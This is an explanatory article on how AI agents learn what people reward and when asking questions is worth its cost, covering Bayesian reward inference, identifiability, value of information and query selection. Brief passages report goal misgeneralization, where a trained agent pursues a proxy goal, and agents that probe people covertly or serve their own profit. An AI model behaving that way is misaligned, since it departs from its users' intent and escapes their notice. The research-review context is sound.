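# How AI agents explore to find out what people will reward

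## What it means to be uncertain about reward

An artificial agent, such as a household robot or a language model, often does not know exactly what the person it works for wants. Reward learning is the part of machine learning that treats this as an inference problem. The agent uses what people do and say as evidence of what they want, and acts on its best interpretation of that evidence. Because some actions produce more evidence than others, the agent also has to explore, which means choosing actions partly for what it will learn from them.

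*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table. The person teaching it by example carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it passes to a human. From those examples, the robot can be fairly sure that the laptop matters, but it can't tell whether the human minds having hot coffee pass close by.

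In reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error, exploration has an older meaning, which is trying different actions to find out which ones bring the most reward. A gambler who doesn't know which slot machine pays best can explore by trying several, because he sees each payout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar conventional set-up, in which a designer defines the reward signal ahead of time and the agent has to find the actions that produce it. The coffee robot can't observe its reward in this way. It can swing the mug past an empty chair a thousand times and learn a good deal about its own joints, but nothing about whether people mind. It can only learn that from people's behaviour, which is evidence about the reward but not the reward itself.

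### Rewards, policies and beliefs

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It describes a task by the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a reward function R attaches a number to every step, depending on the state, the action and the state that results. Here the number stands for how much the person wants that step to happen. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so a whole course of behaviour (a trajectory) earns

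G = R(first step) + γ·R(second step) + γ²·R(third step) + …

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected total reward.

In reward learning, R is unknown, and every candidate for it that fits the evidence so far is a reward hypothesis. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of these candidates the feasible set, and observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the truth. They instead propose choosing whatever does least badly under the worst candidate. The other approach, which explains why an agent would explore, is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hypothesis, and revise it by Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that the person would have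 behaved as they did if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

### How a choice becomes evidence

Bayes' rule needs that chance, so the agent needs a choice model, an assumed link between what people want and what they do. Nearly all of this literature uses the Boltzmann rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person with reward function r who picks option c from a set of options:

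P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / [sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

The person is more likely to choose better options but may still choose worse ones. The parameter β measures how reliably they choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never choose a worse option.

Suppose the coffee robot shows someone two routes. Route A stays well away from people but takes longer, while route B is faster but passes close to them. Under the hypothesis "distance matters", A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Under "speed matters", the values swap. With β = 1, a person who cares about distance picks A with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and a person who cares about speed picks A with probability 0.27. If the robot starts at even odds and the person picks A, its belief in "distance matters" rises to 0.73. A second, independent answer of the same kind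 raises it to 0.88. If the robot had assumed the person was more reliable, with β = 3, the same first answer would have raised its belief to 0.95.

With two options, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between the two rewards matters. Many other kinds of feedback can be modelled the same way once somebody works out what the options were. In Jeon and colleagues' best example, a person who presses a robot's off switch could have let it run, so pressing the switch shows a preference for the robot freezing where it is over finishing what it was doing. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and a shove to the robot's arm is a choice among possible shoves. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this scheme to model demonstrations, comparisons and switching off.

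The Boltzmann rule is a crude model of human psychology. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who followed it perfectly would have to estimate the value of every action exactly and then choose with noise, which hardly describes limited human reasoning. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods also treat β as one fixed number for overall noisiness. A cognitive bias differs from noise because it pushes many answers in the same direction. Merker and colleagues loosen the rule by giving each feature of the task its own β, so that a feature the person ignored has no influence on the modelled answer.

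Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard training method settles on the closest approximation to their actual choice frequencies that the model allows. For example, if people mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the method still returns scores, even though no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

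### Why several hypotheses survive

Even with a correct choice model and unlimited data, more than one hypothesis about the reward can fit the observed behavior. Researchers call this partial identifiability. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a simple example. An agent moves about a grid with walls. From every square, it takes a shortest path to a square marked x and stays there. One hypothesis is that only x is rewarding. Another is that a second square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both hypotheses explain every move in this maze, so watching the agent there for longer would not change the odds between them.

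If the walls are moved so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, the agent will still walk to x if x alone is rewarding. If the agent stops at y instead, the observer can rule out that hypothesis and also learn something about how much y is worth relative to x. At the discount rate of 0.8 that Amin and Singh use in their simulations, an agent that chooses y must value it at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth as much. In their simulations on ten-by-ten grids where the best square was worth 10, the best method they tried that used only a single maze still got some square's value wrong by more than 5.

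An agent can make the same mistake during its own training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn almost the same score, so nobody would notice that the mouse had learned the wrong goal until the cheese was somewhere else. The paper proves that if layouts separating the two goals are rare enough in training, a mouse that heads for the corner still counts as close to optimal.

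Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes what is optimal in their setting, where tasks never end. When a task can end early, though, adding a constant can change what is optimal, because an extra point per step gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, under the usual comparison model, such a constant can change the best policy without changing any predicted preference.

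Whether the leftover ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the agent will do with the reward it has learned. Skalse and colleagues work this out for many kinds of data. If the agent only has to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data arose, most kinds suffice. Moving to an environment where actions have different effects is another matter: for a broad class of data, including demonstrations, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the effects have changed. (That strong form of the result requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.)

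Skalse and colleagues also reach the counterintuitive conclusion that error-prone comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. A person who never errs picks A over B whether A is slightly better or vastly better, so the answers reveal only a ranking. A Boltzmann person picks A 73 per cent of the time when β times the gap in reward is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3, so an agent can infer the size of the gap from the frequency of mistakes. Sizes matter when there is risk, for instance in choosing between a sure B and a gamble on A or something worse. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on endless repetition, and it would be rash to count on real people for either.

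The human preferences used to train language models can leave the reward uncertain, so that accidents of training affect which answers score highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow instructions and collect people's preferences between its outputs. They fit a reward model (a network that scores outputs) to those preferences, then train the language model towards high scores (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may not reflect real disagreement, because Bradley–Terry training fixes scores only up to an added constant. *Helping or Herding?*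 (2023) avoids this problem by comparing the models' choices instead of their raw scores. Its 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, yet two that differed in their pretraining picked a different best answer out of sixteen more than half the time. Some of the sixteen answers were presumably near ties, but adding a constant to a model's scores cannot change which answer scores highest.

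### From preference elicitation to RLHF

The problem is older than machine learning. Economists and decision analysts had long practised preference elicitation, inferring people's utilities from their answers to set questions, such as whether they would take a sure thing or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. Stuart Russell posed inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from observed behaviour, in 1998, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) credits him with seeing at once that the problem has no unique answer. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which treats "degeneracy", the large set of rewards that fit the behaviour, as a key issue throughout. Learning from comparisons developed separately. Kaufmann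 and colleagues trace it to two groups who independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and then to the 2017 work of Paul Christiano and colleagues, which people now cite as the start of RLHF although it did not use the name. Assistance games, which treat the person and the agent as partners with one reward function that only the person knows, developed in parallel. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, and by Lambert's account it is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, and attributes this to the engineering route by which RLHF arrived. As a result, the older field's concern about degeneracy may not have carried over to RLHF.

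### Watching, asking and probing

An agent can narrow its belief about the reward by watching people's deliberate demonstrations or by observing traces they leave unintentionally. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up by a front door, from which a robot could infer that somebody cares about tidy shoes. Watching can require no extra effort from people, but the agent can't choose what evidence it gets. Kaufmann and colleagues add that good demonstrations are hard to get for many tasks, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. For example, someone may drive faster than they would like to be driven.

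The agent can also ask the person to choose between options, and it decides what the choice is about. Merker and colleagues' robot, unsure only about distance to the human, shows two trajectories that differ only in that distance and tells the person which feature to look at. They prefer this to requesting more demonstrations, because someone who has already had trouble conveying the point would have to try again. A query still takes the person's time, and what people say about a case may differ from how they would react to it in real life.

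The remaining way is to probe, which means acting and seeing what happens. The robot moves the mug a little closer than usual and observes whether the person leans away, pushes the arm aside or reaches for the off switch. The calculation is the same as before, since the person chooses between intervening and letting the robot continue, and even doing nothing is evidence if they were paying attention. Unlike someone who answers a query, though, the person may never learn that the robot came close to see how they would react.

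A learner that only observes an agent can still run experiments if it chooses the agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh's learner does this by picking the mazes. If it can build any maze, it can offer the agent a choice between each square and a gamble between the best and worst squares, much as a decision analyst would with a human client, and adjust the odds until the agent's choice flips. The number of experiments then grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares and of the precision required. This assumes that the learner may rearrange somebody else's surroundings at will. Whether any such experiment is worth running depends on its value of information, which is how much it can be expected to improve later decisions, and on the burden it places on the people involved.

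## When finding out is worth the cost

A robot tidying an office finds loose papers on a desk. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, based on what it has seen of the owner's habits. Clearing them scores +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner wanted to keep them. Tidying around them scores +4 either way. The owner is in a meeting down the hall, and the robot has to decide whether to interrupt and ask.

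If the robot clears the papers without asking, it gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so it should tidy around them and get 4 instead. If it knew whether the papers were rubbish, it would clear them when they were and tidy around them when they weren't, which averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. An answer is therefore worth at most 8.2 − 4 = 4.2.

The owner's answer may not be perfect, because the owner may be thinking of a different pile. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever way the truth lies. Bayes' rule then gives the robot these two possibilities:

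| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Belief that the papers are rubbish | Best action | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rubbish" | 0.66 | 0.955 | Clear them | 8.64 |
| "Keep" | 0.34 | 0.206 | Tidy around them | 4 |

The average is 0.66 × 8.64 + 0.34 × 4 = 7.06. Asking is worth 7.06 − 4 = 3.06, so the robot should ask when the penalty for interrupting is less than that.

All of the 3.06 comes from the chance that the answer changes what the robot does. Clearing is better than tidying around the papers only when the robot is more than 80 per cent sure they are rubbish. If the owner's answers were right only 60 per cent of the time, hearing "rubbish" would raise the robot's belief from 70 to 78 per cent, and it would still tidy around them. The question would then have no value on its own, although its information gain would be positive.

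The calculation also assumes that scores under different reward hypotheses share a scale. Boutilier, a computer scientist who works on preference elicitation, warns that decisions based on averaging over possible utility functions are sensitive to how those functions are represented. In the desk example, multiplying both scores under "keep" by ten, to −200 and 40, doesn't change what is best under either hypothesis, as before. But it makes the 90 per cent answer worthless, because the robot now does better to leave the papers alone even after hearing "rubbish".

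### Planning over beliefs

A robot that works in the office for a year faces many such choices, and what it learns at one desk may help at the next. To plan for this, it can treat the person's reward function as a hidden part of the world's state. It always knows its own belief b about that function, so it can plan over pairs (s, b), where s is the visible state.

For each action, including asking, it works out the expected immediate reward by averaging over the reward hypotheses. It lists what it might observe next and how likely each observation is. For each one it updates its belief, and then adds the value of acting as well as possible from there. The result is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it:

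V(s, b) = max over actions a of { Σ b(R)·R(s, a) − c(a) + γ·Σ P(o | s, b, a)·V(s′, b′) }

The first sum runs over reward hypotheses R. The second runs over observations o, each consisting of the next state s′ and whatever the person says or does. The belief after that observation is b′. If a is a question, c(a) is the cost of asking it. A policy that always picks the maximising action is Bayes-optimal.

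The equation contains no bonus for learning. Asking a question gives the robot no immediate reward and subtracts c, so it can be the best action only if V(s′, b′) is higher on average after the robot gets the answer.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) models advising a user with the user's utility function as a hidden state that stays fixed. Questions carry a penalty for the mental burden they impose, answers contain errors at known rates, and making a recommendation ends the process. The paper also mentions a variation in which the system maximises its own profit, using what it learns about users to predict what they will buy. Users might then want to conceal their preferences. The same equation covers both cases, but R is the user's reward in the first and the system's profit in the second, so a high value of information doesn't imply that the person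 answering benefits.

A Bayes-optimal agent usually scores less at first than an agent that already knows everything. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The car has to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which slows its first lap. A Bayes-optimal agent can still score far more than one that keeps no record of what it has tried. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) describes a branching tree with a reward at one unknown end point. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 end points. An agent that crosses off each one it has tried is certain to find the reward eventually, while the best policy that ignores its history has an expected return of 1/1,024. However, the agent in this example sees at once whether it has found the reward, which an agent trying to please a person often can't.

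### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a Bayesian agent's decision. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage as well as Good, and extends the result to uncertain evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners.

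Waiting for an answer can't be worse on average than deciding now, because an agent that waits can still take the same action whatever the answer is. It can also choose the best action for each answer, whereas an agent that decides now has to choose one action to cover them all.

A graph of the robot's best expected score in the desk example, plotted against its belief p that the papers are rubbish, shows the same thing. The line is flat at 4 until p reaches 0.8, then climbs along 30p − 20. Asking changes the belief from 0.7 to either 0.955 or 0.206, which average 0.7 when weighted by their probabilities. Because the line only bends upwards, the weighted average of its heights at those two points can't be lower than its height at 0.7. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that, in general, the best expected value is the upper edge of a set of straight lines,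 one per action, and so is always convex. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that have a sequence of decisions ahead of them.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the theorem's assumptions. The observation must be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities. Making it must not change anything that determines how well the available actions succeed. The agent must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the highest expected value. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average result, judged by the agent's beliefs before it looks, so someone who bets on a racing tip may still lose their stake.

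In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out, for free, who the novel's villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers not to find out. Similarly, a robot that asks someone whether they would enjoy a surprise party spoils the surprise. More generally, an agent whose actions can influence which conclusion the evidence will support may do better by avoiding information.

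Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example, in which a clock has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions, and you can see at a glance where it points only to within one place either side. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become fairly confident that the number is even, and you are wrong. The same happens at every position. If you can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar, looking first guarantees that you buy the losing bet. The example depends on your not knowing exactly what evidence you received, and philosophers dispute whether that is possible. A robot that logs its sensor readings and has a correct model of how imprecise they are probably avoids this problem.

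*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't carry over to agents that have imprecise beliefs instead of a single set of probabilities, under the existing decision theories for such agents.

The assumption that fails most often with people is that looking is free. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that buyers who could inspect goods for free would want to inspect more and more. If a designer leaves c, which includes the owner's lost time, out of the robot's calculation, the robot has no reason to hold back any question that might change a decision.

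### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, first presented at a 2016 workshop) studies agents that must pay to see their rewards. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to pay a fee to see the reward it earned. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where having doctors evaluate each further patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the two treatments' average results are almost the same. Standard methods for choosing between treatments don't take the £5,000 into account when deciding whether to continue.

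Krueger and colleagues show that, for a row of slot machines with fixed odds and a known number of rounds, the best strategy is to pay to see the payouts for a while and then never pay again. If the agent doesn't look in one round, it learns nothing new and has fewer rounds left to use anything it might learn later. So if looking wasn't worth the fee in that round, it won't be worth it in any later round.

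In tasks with many states, the agent can be more selective about which rewards it asks to see. It should never ask to see a reward that it will receive whatever it does, such as the reward for the opening position in chess. It can also learn how its actions affect the world without seeing any rewards, and use that knowledge to decide which rewards are worth asking about.

The fee makes the worst-case loss grow faster. Over n rounds, the loss compared with always choosing the best machine grows as n^(2/3), against n^(1/2) for ordinary slot machines. At 10,000 rounds that is roughly 460 against 100, ignoring constants. Telling two nearly equal machines apart takes many observations. In the ordinary problem the agent loses little while making them, because the worse machine's rewards are almost as good, but here it must also pay the full fee for each observation.

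Exact planning quickly becomes impossible. If each machine either pays out or doesn't, the agent's belief depends on how many wins and losses it has seen on each. With K machines and n rounds, the number of possible beliefs grows as n^(2K). Krueger and colleagues ran one of their tests with six machines and 10,000 rounds, which would give on the order of 10^48 possible beliefs. A household robot would also have to plan over the state of the house.

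### Shortcuts and where they fail

The simplest approximation is one-step lookahead, in which the robot values each question as though it were the last. Suppose asking about the papers reduces the robot's reward by 0.5, and the owner has just said "keep", so the robot's belief in "rubbish" is down to 0.21. One more answer can raise it back to 0.7 at most, which is too low to justify clearing the papers, so a robot using one-step lookahead values the question at zero and stops asking. But at 0.7 another question would be worth 3.06. The robot has a 26.5 per cent chance of returning to 0.7, so asking again is worth 0.265 × (3.06 − 0.5), or about 0.68. That is more than the 0.5 it would lose by asking, so a robot using full planning would ask again.

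This assumes that the errors in the owner's two answers are independent. An owner who had the wrong pile in mind the first time will probably have it in mind the second time too, and then asking again wouldn't help.

Boutilier gives a larger case. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and each of six options gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes. A seventh option guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user loves one neighbouring pair and dislikes the other four outcomes, but the system doesn't know which pair it is. One answer can at best narrow the possibilities to two pairs, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.73, so one-step lookahead asks nothing and recommends the safe option. A few questions, each with a penalty of 0.02, would find the right pair, worth about 0.95. Boutilier's sequential planner did ask them, although its rough approximations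 sometimes made it repeat questions unnecessarily.

Thompson sampling, a popular way to explore, draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's belief and acts as if it were true. This works well in ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent sees the result and corrects itself. When seeing the reward carries a penalty, an agent using Thompson sampling never chooses to see it, because an agent that takes a hypothesis as true has nothing to find out. At the desk, the robot would draw "rubbish" 70 per cent of the time and clear the papers, for an average score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. That is less than half of what it would get by always tidying around them. Schulze and Evans show that optimism, which assumes uncertain actions will turn out well, fails for the same reason.

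*EUBRL* (2025) describes another shortcut, in which the agent holds its belief fixed while planning and updates it only afterwards. On its own, this has the same weakness, because an agent that plans as if its beliefs will never change has no reason to ask a question.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for planning further ahead. The agent estimates how many observations it would take to change which option it prefers, and pays only if their total cost is less than some multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. In their slot-machine tests, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given fee, but it held up better when the fee changed.

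Tree search comes closest to the Bellman equation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes a method in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its belief, simulates an episode in which that hypothesis is true, and records the score at each branch of a tree of possible histories. It repeats this with fresh draws. Unlike in Thompson sampling, choices within the tree depend only on what the agent would have observed by then, so the simulated agent has to learn the truth as a real one would. With unlimited simulations, the values converge on the Bayes-optimal ones. Guez and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the rewards but not how the world works. On a standard maze, their method scored 965, against 818 for the next best method.

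Schulze and Evans found that when rewards were hidden, an agent using this search almost never paid to see them. Looking is worth the fee only if the agent uses what it saw over many later rounds, and the simulated agent didn't do that. They changed the method so that the simulated agent learns during each simulation. With two slot machines that paid out 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and a fee of 0.5 per look, the new version scored close to an agent that knew from the start which machine was better but still paid for three looks.

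Results on larger tasks were less encouraging. On 25 random problems with five states each, the new search averaged 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that asks about the reward the first few times it tries each action and then stops asking. On a ten-state problem lasting 50 episodes, the search scored 32.9 against the rule's 42.9, because the same number of simulations had to cover a far bigger tree. Schulze and Evans note that their test problems suited the simple rule and that they had tuned its one setting on similar tasks. Still, the search is far from being able to plan a year of questions to an office worker, since it fell behind the simple rule with only ten states.

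More recent methods either reduce the compute needed for the approximation or skip the calculation. *VariBASed* (2026) uses neural networks to approximate the belief, then searches over sampled futures. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks a person for feedback only when learning stalls, within a fixed budget.

### When the prior or the choice model is wrong

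"Bayes-optimal" means best by the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the robot starts 99 per cent sure that papers on desks are rubbish, when the true figure is 70 per cent. If it asked and the owner said "keep", an answer that is 90 per cent reliable, its belief would fall only to 92 per cent and it would still clear the papers. Since the answer wouldn't change what it does, the robot sees no value in asking. It never asks, and it averages 1 when it could have averaged 7.06. If it doesn't see the owner's reaction either, it will never learn that its belief is wrong.

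Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove an extreme version for AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment. For any policy, they construct a prior that gives high probability to a world where departing from that policy brings zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, that world looks exactly like the others, so the agent never gets evidence against it. The agent therefore keeps following the policy unless it already expects very little reward from doing so.

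Ordinary priors cause a milder problem. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that in such general settings a Bayes-optimal agent eventually decides that the expected payoff doesn't justify exploring further, and it may stop while it is still wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes exceptions for some classes of environment where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Those exceptions don't cover an agent that might throw away somebody's papers, because it couldn't undo that mistake.

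Alternatively, an agent can do without a prior and assume the worst about rewards it never observes. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study agents that see rewards only under certain conditions, such as when a human supervisor is present. Their algorithm first has the agent observe every reward it can. If the agent still hasn't seen an action's reward after enough attempts, it assumes the lowest possible value. It may miss a high reward this way, but it doesn't mistake a supervisor's absence for approval.

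A wrong choice model can make asking harmful. Suppose the robot believes that the owner's answers are right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60. It expects 7.06 from asking but gets 3.64, which is less than the 4 it had without asking, even before subtracting the penalty for the interruption. Underestimating the owner's accuracy also reduces the robot's reward. If it assumes 60 per cent when the true figure is 90, it doesn't ask and gets only 4.

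Something like this may have happened in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which applied one-step lookahead to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two language models from 2025. The model states its probabilities for what the user wants, predicts how the user would answer each candidate question, and asks the best one only if its estimated value exceeds a set fee. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a guessing game where a correct animal earned 1 and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, Gemini scored 5.01 at a fee of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a fee of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, a rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the fee shouldn't do worse on average than never asking. The model most likely overestimated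 the value of the answers, and Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

The researchers chose the fee in these tests and kept it the same for every question. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the real mental effort of answering is an unsolved problem. They add that a question can draw out sensitive information, such as a medical symptom, and that users should be free not to answer.

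## Choosing which question to ask

A robot that asks questions by showing people pairs of movements has an enormous number of pairs to choose from, and most would teach it very little. Exact planning is feasible only in tiny problems, so methods for active reward learning usually score each candidate question, ask the one with the highest score, and repeat.

### The query loop

In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) describe a typical system, DemPref. It assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Each reward hypothesis is then a list of weights, ω. The robot works through these steps:

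1. It generates candidate queries, each a pair of trajectories. To save time, the researchers prepared 500,000 random pairs in advance for many of their tests.
2. It draws a sample of hypotheses from its belief and uses the choice model to predict how a person would answer each query under each hypothesis.
3. It scores the queries by how much it expects to learn from the answers.
4. It shows the person the highest-scoring pair and asks which trajectory they prefer.
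5. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
6. It stops if no query is worth its cost, and otherwise starts again.

Most of the research concerns the score.

### Why identical options can score highest

Write P(q | Q, ω) for the chance that a person with weights ω gives answer q to query Q. Averaging this over the robot's belief gives p(q), the robot's own forecast of the answer. Volume removal, a leading method in the late 2010s, uses only that forecast:

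volume removal(Q) = 1 − Σ p(q)²

When a person answers a question, hypotheses that made the answer unlikely lose most of their weight. Volume removal scores the question by the average weight lost. With two options, the score peaks at 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical trajectories also reach this maximum, because the robot can't predict which one someone will pick, even though it learns nothing from the choice. Volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring query tended to get stuck on a different query.

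Information gain corrects this by subtracting a second term:

information gain(Q) = H(p) − Σ b(ω)·H(P(· | Q, ω))

Here b(ω) is the robot's belief in ω, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the hypotheses. A query scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person would find it obvious.

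Suppose the coffee robot is evenly split between "distance matters" and "speed matters", and can offer three different pairs of routes:

| Difference between the routes | Chance that the person picks the route that suits them | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Small | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these queries. *CRED* (2026) lists two other common scores, the entropy of the predicted answer and how much several separately trained reward models disagree. The entropy score is information gain without the second term, so it also ranks identical options highest.

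Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated people for each. Learning was faster with information gain on all four. They then tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and object-tossing, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

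The 2019 paper also claimed a proof that picking the most informative question each time does nearly as well as the best possible series of questions. The 2021 paper withdrew this guarantee because the proof requires that a question never become more informative after the robot has heard other answers, which sometimes happens.

### Information that changes nothing

Information gain counts every bit equally, whether or not the robot can use it. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has only four moves to collect food for someone on a small grid. Either of two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, but one collects an apple and the other collects corn.

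Suppose the robot gives even odds that the person likes pears, and the person would always answer correctly. Asking about pears then yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can, but the answer doesn't change the robot's route. If the robot asks whether the person prefers apples or corn, the answer might be right only 73 per cent of the time and so yield only 0.16 bits, but it would raise the chance of bringing the preferred food from 50 to 73 per cent.

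Value of information captures the difference. In the same notation, where a stands for anything the robot could do afterwards, it is

value of information(Q) = Σ p(q)·[max over a of E(R(a) | q)] − max over a of E(R(a))

The pear question scores zero. Because this is one-step lookahead, so does any question that is useful only in combination with a later one.

Another way to focus on decisions is to consider regret. If ξ₁ is the best trajectory under hypothesis R₁ and ξ₂ is the best under R₂, the regret when the robot acts on R₂ but the person's reward function is R₁ is R₁(ξ₁) − R₁(ξ₂). Wilde and colleagues proposed a maximum-regret method in 2020. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the method asks people to compare trajectories that do well under one hypothesis and badly under another, so its questions focus on the mistakes that would lose the most reward. It works only for comparisons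 of whole trajectories.

Lindner and colleagues' own method handles other kinds of question, such as ratings of short clips. The robot draws reward functions from its belief and works out a good policy for each. This is Thompson sampling, but here it only supplies candidate policies and doesn't decide whether to ask. The robot then finds the two candidates for which it is most uncertain about the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂), where G(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn. It asks the question that would tell it most about that difference.

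They tested this with simulated feedback on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged walker, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 answers, the new method's policies fell short of the best possible return by 2.4 for the swimmer and 2.2 for the walker. With ordinary information gain, the shortfalls were 13.3 and 17.2, no better than the 11.8 and 15 from random questions. The new method's reward model was accurate where it affected what the robot did, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

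The new method took about 40 hours of computing per run, compared with two or three. Its advantage varied by task. In a driving simulation, it barely beat information gain. On eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few.

### Asking about choices nobody faces yet

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be a poor choice for learning a reward function that has to work in new environments. A robot that ignores pears because it can't usefully reach them will know nothing about pears if the walls are later moved. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had worked on learning rewards that carry over to new environments in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018).

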